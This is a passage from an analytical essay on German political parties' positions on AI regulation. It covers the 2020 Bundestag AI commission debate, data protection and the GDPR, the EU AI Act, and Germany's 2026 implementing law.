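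Christmann saw great opportunities for AI in modelling the course of the pandemic and in testing. She said AI could recognize a coronavirus infection from the sound of a cough, but she cited no study. Medical AI would need pools of data, and she considered Europe's data protection standards an advantage in building trustworthy systems. The health group, which she chaired, had recommended that patients be able to release their data for research voluntarily, in stages and revocably. It had also complained that 16 state data protection laws and 16 state hospital laws slowed innovation. This is compatible with the Greens' objection in the economy group, because a country can replace differing state laws with a uniform one and still keep a high level of protection.

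### A European path, with or without America

The Greens had wanted a European approach from the start. In a motion of November 2018, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (2018) rejected a blind race with the United States and China and proposed combining national efforts in an independent European approach that respects social justice and civil liberties. They said that a consistent legal framework was a condition for using AI and would not hinder it. Two years later Christmann praised the "European spirit" of the commission's report and said it went further than the government's AI strategy, which she considered too national.

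Sitte had found no distinct European concept in the same report. She and Christmann were probably looking for different things. Christmann, like the majority, wanted Europe to have the experts and technology to help decide how AI develops. Sitte wanted Europe to stop treating AI mainly as a contest between economies.

Danyal Bayaz, the Greens' second speaker, was even closer to the majority. He argued that if Europe wants to be a champion in the ethics of AI, it must also become a champion in using it, because only those who build technology can set norms that others follow. The economy group, of which he was a full member, had written that a pioneer in ethics has little prospect of success without technical skills, robust infrastructure and viable business models.

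His main example of German weakness was the state's own data. During the pandemic, politicians were making economic decisions with partly outdated information. Figures on insolvencies were more than six months old, and the latest tax data sometimes dated from 2014. Public databases were often incomplete, inconsistent and badly linked. He concluded that Germany needed a good data strategy, because even the best algorithm cannot produce good results from bad data.

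Bayaz wanted a joint project with the Americans, on speech recognition or the fight against cancer for example, and justified it by shared values such as democracy and human rights. He objected to treating the United States and China as equally distant, as Sitte did when she drew a parallel between Chinese and American surveillance.

### Who sees which information

The dissenting opinion that Christmann mentioned in her speech was about social media. She cited the tense situation in the United States, where the presidential election was still undecided, as proof of how fragile democracy can be. She said that AI can determine who sees which information or disinformation, and that the Greens had demanded clear rules for this in an opinion of their own, but she did not describe the rules.

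She was concerned about how posts spread. Deleting illegal posts does little about this, because much disinformation is legal and does its damage when a recommendation system shows it to millions of people. The majority had wanted more transparency from the platforms. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“* (2020), a summary of the media group's results, the majority also recommended making content from publishers, public broadcasters and other quality media easy to find on all networks, and improving people's skills in dealing with digital news. These measures help users who look for reliable information more than those who read whatever the platform shows them.

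Clear rules could require platforms to show false posts to fewer people, but then someone would have to decide what is false, and the AfD's objection to private or state control of debate would apply. Rules could instead limit the selection of posts by how long they hold users' attention. This would avoid the problem because it would treat true and false posts alike, but it would probably target disinformation less precisely.

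By 2026 the Greens still saw recommendation systems as part of the problem with platforms, but they focused more on harm to young users than to elections. Bündnis 90/Die Grünen's *Bessere Plattformen für alle* (2026), a position paper published in April, accused platform operators of using addictive designs to keep young people online as long as possible and maximize profits. The party saw a danger to mental and physical health, partly because algorithms amplify ideals of beauty and achievement.

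The Greens' motion on trustworthy AI, which failed in committee alongside Die Linke's, dealt mainly with supervision under the new European rules.

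## CDU/CSU, FDP and SPD: how early and how strictly to regulate

Those European rules address how much the state should demand of an AI system before anyone uses it, a question that had divided Germany's governing parties in 2020. The CDU/CSU and the SPD supported the commission's report but still filed dissenting opinions, as did the opposition FDP.

### The commission's recommendations on risk

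Schröder and Röspel reprint three recommendations on risk from the general part of the report. The commission wanted Germany to press for a uniform EU strategy that built on the European Commission's white paper of February 2020, with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments. It wanted companies and authorities to develop practical risk management through standards and good examples. It also wanted to limit requirements to high-risk uses and to base a system's legally required transparency on how critical the system is in each use.

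Nearly every group could accept this wording because it left the hardest choices open. The commission listed both approval procedures and voluntary commitments. Only the former are ex ante regulation, meaning rules that a system must meet before it goes into use. The commission also did not settle how many risk levels there should be.

The coalition had reached a similar position seven weeks earlier in *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), a joint Bundestag motion on the white paper. The European Commission had proposed two risk levels, high and low, and the CDU/CSU and SPD wanted to examine whether two were enough. They pointed out that the same application can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and that an assessment must cover both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

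The two groups also pointed out a problem with ex ante regulation: a single check before launch can miss faults that develop later. A system that keeps learning can change after the test phase, because nobody can fully predict what data it will receive in use. This is a better argument for continued monitoring than for skipping the first check, and the groups did not reject such checks. They wanted to consider certification but warned that an overly detailed scheme would slow innovation, and they agreed that people must oversee high-risk systems.

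### The CDU/CSU: context instead of fine risk classes

Nadine Schön, the CDU/CSU's first speaker on 5 November 2020, said that the report and the dissenting opinions reflected her group's wish to focus on opportunities. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung* (2020), she wanted regulation to start from the specific context of use and not to divide AI into fine-grained risk classes. Her colleague Stefan Sauer warned that too many rules would weaken competitiveness.

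Regulating by context and regulating by risk class are more compatible than Schön suggested. The same image recognition software can sort holiday photos or identify suspects, so assigning it a risk class requires looking at the context first. The practical disagreement is about how many risk classes there should be and whether one law should cover all sectors. The joint motion noted that medicine and road traffic already have their own approval rules, and called for any AI law to fit in with them. That works where a sector has a regulator experienced in approving products, but less well for software that ranks job applicants, which no authority had to approve.

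Industry had already objected to dividing risk into many classes. In 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the government, had proposed five levels of risk. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, complained in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020) that the scheme ascribed a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine, and expected it to lead to overregulation and bureaucracy. The commission wanted no special duties at the lowest level, which weakens the example. However, a company would still have to work out which level its product belongs to, and a scale with more levels has more borderline cases.

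Schön also wanted spaces where developers could test systems under relaxed rules. The European Commission had spoken of an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust", and she wanted to add one "of agility". There was little conflict with the SPD here, since the joint motion used the same phrase. The project group on the economy had discussed such "sandboxes" in 2019, according to its summary, *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz, 2019). Falko Mohrs (SPD) defended them in the debate, but insisted that every experiment have a clearly defined purpose and not be used to set aside inconvenient rules.

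### Careful use of data instead of minimisation

The CDU/CSU wanted to go further on data. Schön called for a move from *Datensparsamkeit* (collecting as little data as possible) to *Datensorgfalt* (handling data with care). She wanted data pools and data trustees, who manage data on behalf of others, and said her group had argued for this approach in its dissenting opinion. The group had also used the term *Datensorgfalt* in its *Positionspapier zur Datenstrategie* of May 2020, which called for conscientious handling instead of minimisation and for the greatest possible economic and social return from data.

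Two principles in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bear on this. Data minimisation allows an organization to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Purpose limitation requires it to specify that purpose when it collects the data and bars it from later using them for an incompatible one. Fines for breaches can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

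A shop that delivers parcels needs its customers' addresses but not their dates of birth, so data minimisation forbids it from requiring dates of birth. If careful handling replaced minimisation, the shop could collect them too, as long as it kept them safe and used them responsibly. This would help AI developers most when they do not yet know which data will be useful. Customers would bear more of the risk, because the extra data could be stolen, and regulators often discover careless handling only after it has done damage.

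Data minimisation sets no fixed limit on how much data developers may use, though. If a diagnostic model needs a million scans, a developer with a legal basis for using them may use a million. Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, told the Bundestag in 2024 that using data, including personal data, had obvious potential. He added that the GDPR requires developers to consider data protection when they design an application. In his view, developers can both use data and protect it if they consider protection early enough.

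Developers can also avoid the GDPR by training on anonymous data, but this is difficult. *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), a submission by the digital policy association D64, quotes a consultation's starting thesis that complete anonymization is usually not reliable with the amounts of data AI models need. D64 had reservations about this thesis.

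Elvan Korkmaz-Emre (SPD) told the Bundestag that she had been astonished to read several dissenting opinions that called for deleting purpose limitation or data minimisation, but she did not say whose they were. In her view, the GDPR protects people, not data, and its standards had won recognition around the world. Schön had not said whether she wanted to change the GDPR or only interpret it more generously. The Bundestag alone could not have deleted either principle, because the GDPR is EU law. Purpose limitation is also in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which allows the processing of personal data only "for specified purposes".

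The commission's majority wanted to keep the balance it thought the GDPR had struck between data protection and innovation. In passages that Schröder and Röspel reprint, it proposed to clear up legal doubts about AI partly through codes of conduct and certification. It also suggested examining whether deliberately re-identifying people from anonymized data should be a crime. This would suit the CDU/CSU's approach quite well, since it would punish the misuse of data without restricting its collection.

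### The FDP: no speed limit from the last runner

Mario Brandenburg said the FDP had used dissenting opinions sparingly. He saw no sense in spending two years looking for a compromise and then writing a treatise on how his group would have done everything better. He said the FDP had dissented only where it disliked the general approach or where the text contradicted its convictions, and gave ex ante regulation as an example.

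He opposed it for two reasons. First, AI was not yet widespread enough in Germany for citizens to judge it for themselves, because people learn to judge a technology only by using it. Second, Germany was not a leader in many fields. He said that demanding strict rules from that position was like being last in a race and asking for a speed limit for the others.

The factual premise was sound, since only 6 percent of companies in Germany used AI in 2020, according to the summary of the project group on work published by the Bundestag. But learning by use works best when the user can see the result. Someone who tries a translation program soon notices its mistakes, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn that software sorted the applications. A check before launch matters most for these hidden uses.

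The comparison with the race also leaves out that European rules bind everyone who sells in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. The rules might still hurt smaller companies more, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and documentation over many more customers. That is a good argument for simple rules and help for small firms, but not for letting dangerous systems reach the market unchecked.

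Brandenburg also wanted more optimism and more technological neutrality. He regarded AI as a tool and objected to attempts to solve old social problems through rules for one technology. Daniela Kluckert complained that politicians often used ethical questions as an excuse when they were merely too lazy to decide. She proposed that every ministry pick ten AI applications, invite bids for them and put them into use.

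In spring 2021 the FDP set out its programme in a separate motion, *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten*, whose title calls for citizens who can judge technology for themselves. Its 18 demands included information campaigns, better access to data and sandboxes in places such as a particular hospital or stretch of motorway. The FDP also asked for rules that would make the results of algorithms traceable. It was more cautious than the CDU/CSU about reforming the GDPR, and wanted to look at the European Commission's review and at feedback from industry and consumer groups before deciding on reforms.

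All five other groups voted against the motion in committee on 5 May 2021, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021). The CDU/CSU thus voted against sandboxes that Schön had called for six months earlier. Its vote probably reflects how coalitions treat opposition motions more than the group's view of sandboxes. The government told the committee that it had already taken the commission's recommendations into account when it updated its AI strategy in December 2020.

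### The SPD: precaution and a say for employees

René Röspel based the SPD's case on the precautionary principle, which allows the state to act against a serious danger before anyone has fully proved it. He wanted graded risk management at important points and regulation where it made sense. He said people without special knowledge of AI usually told him they feared that a machine would take someone's job and that an algorithm would make decisions about them.

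He did not think a net gain in jobs was enough. If robots replace ten forklift drivers and 20 new jobs appear elsewhere, he argued, the SPD still has to ask what happens to the ten drivers. He proposed training, support and stronger co-determination. That September, the SPD parliamentary group had also called for co-determination, transparency and training, and said the SPD's task on the commission was to make sure employees' interests were not disregarded.

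Co-determination can work as an early check. A works council that learns of a system for selecting applicants or monitoring work before the employer installs it can raise objections while the system is still easy to change. The council knows the workplace better than an outside authority, but it may need expert help to understand the software, and many small firms have no works council.

The SPD filed its own dissenting opinion. Korkmaz-Emre thanked Jan Kuhlen, one of the SPD's experts, and D64 for their part in it. According to her summary, lawmakers must first consider the risk an application poses to individuals and society, and only then define the requirements. She called for several levels because an Instagram filter and an autonomous weapon need different treatment. Die Linke also wanted rules that tighten as risks rise. Nobody in the debate said who had written the six replies, so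 it is unclear whether the SPD wrote any of them.

Korkmaz-Emre warned against hasty rules and wanted lawmakers to work out the right requirements gradually, on the basis of evidence. To make that possible, anyone who uses an algorithmic system would have to disclose it. Her approach meets part of Brandenburg's objection, since lawmakers would learn from experience, but unlike him she would put the duty to disclose first.

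Lothar Schröder compared the results with his union's 21 demands, which gives some idea of how much the SPD's side achieved on work. In his overview, which he and Röspel print, he judged 15 demands fully met, four partly met and two unmet. The partly met demands were for a fair distribution of work, social insurance contributions from platform operators, a legal right to lifelong training, and a data protection law for employees. The unmet ones concerned state-funded part-time training and whistleblowers. The overview is generous in places. For example, he marked as met the demand for a binding check for dangers before any use of AI, although the general part limits requirements to high-risk uses and the FDP had dissented over ex ante regulation.

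German law has since moved closer to the unions' position on some of these points. Since 2021, works councils that have to assess an AI system have been able to call in an expert without first proving they need one. A general law protecting whistleblowers followed in 2023.

### What the EU AI Act decided

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, settled much of the dispute in favour of ex ante regulation. Its stated aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to support innovation (Article 1, reproduced in the Universität Potsdam's *Erwägungsgründe zur KI*, 2025). The Act bans some practices, sets special requirements for high-risk systems and imposes transparency duties on certain others, such as chatbots. Most remaining systems face few new duties. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight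 possible and show that it meets the requirements.

This is close to the SPD's graded model and to the commission's wish to focus on high-risk uses. The CDU/CSU also got part of what it wanted. The Act lists many high-risk systems by use, for example in recruitment, education and policing. It exempts some systems in these fields if they perform only a narrow task and pose no significant risk. Each member state must set up at least one sandbox or share one with others. The classes remain disputed. *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen*, an analysis by the civil rights organization Humanistische Union, argues that they do not follow the risks to fundamental rights consistently enough. It also criticizes exceptions that let the police use otherwise banned applications.

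A list of uses can go out of date, so the Act provides for regular reviews. The European Commission's *Bericht gemäß Artikel 112 Absatz 1 der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) examines whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk systems need revision.

The positions taken in 2020 are hard to apply to general-purpose models. A large language model can write a poem, rank applicants or help with a medical diagnosis, so regulators have no single context to judge. The AI Act therefore places some duties directly on the developers of such models, whatever their customers do with them. Schön's approach would still work for a hospital or an employer that uses the model, but it gives little guidance on what duties the developer should have. Korkmaz-Emre's risk levels have the same weakness, because she too started from the application.

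The FDP later shared responsibility for the EU's AI Act. Brandenburg had joked in the debate that his party would take over a digital ministry at the end of 2021, and it did get the ministry for digital affairs and transport. The federal government of the SPD, Greens and FDP agreed to the EU Council's position on the Act in December 2022 but stated that it still saw room for improvement, according to a paper published by the Bundestag. The CDU/CSU, by then in opposition, tabled a motion in 2023 calling for Germany to play a committed and innovation-friendly part in shaping the law, according to the Bundestag.

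Whether the Act slows Europe down is still disputed. In a paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag, committees of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, recommended calling the law an obstacle to innovation that needs further adjustment. In their accompanying reasons, they wrote that the Act undoubtedly burdens companies, especially small ones and start-ups, but does not threaten the economic development of Germany and the EU as a whole. This supports Brandenburg's worry about slower runners more than his case against ex ante regulation.

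### The German implementing law

In June 2026 the Bundestag passed a law implementing the Act in Germany. It makes the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the central supervisor unless a specialized authority is responsible. According to heise's *Bundestag passes AI law*, the CDU/CSU and SPD, again in coalition, voted for it, and the AfD, the Greens and Die Linke voted against. Die Linke had abstained in committee, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. The FDP had no vote because it had lost all its seats in the February 2025 election.

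The law contains much that Schön and Mohrs had wanted in 2020. The agency will advise companies and run at least one real-world laboratory where they can test new applications. The Bundestag also adopted a resolution in favour of a framework with little bureaucracy. The law professor Philipp Hacker had welcomed the draft's attempt to give companies a single point of contact for bans, high-risk systems and transparency duties. In the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, he noted that the European Commission remains responsible for supervising general-purpose models. The CDU/CSU and SPD had been sceptical of a central European supervisor in their 2020 motion, so the EU went further on this point than they wanted.

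Supervision will cost the federal government about €15.9 million a year and the states €33.1 million. Companies that fail to cooperate or provide information face fines of up to €50,000, while the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices.

Critics worried most about the state's own use of AI. In *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, Sombetzki (2026) had asked the digital committee in March 2026, on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, for independent and competent supervision of high-risk systems in public hands. An earlier ministry draft had provided for an independent market surveillance chamber, as the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes* shows. Data protection authorities wanted to supervise particularly sensitive systems themselves. According to heise, AlgorithmWatch complained after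 the vote that authorities still did not have to enter their AI systems in a public register. Bitkom worried instead that identical systems could be assessed differently because the federal states take part in enforcement.

The dispute over data also continued. Die Linke's failed motion of June 2026 against loosening the AI Act also opposed GDPR exceptions for AI, according to the Bundestag. The SPD voted against the motion, but this does not prove that the party had given up Korkmaz-Emre's defence of the GDPR.
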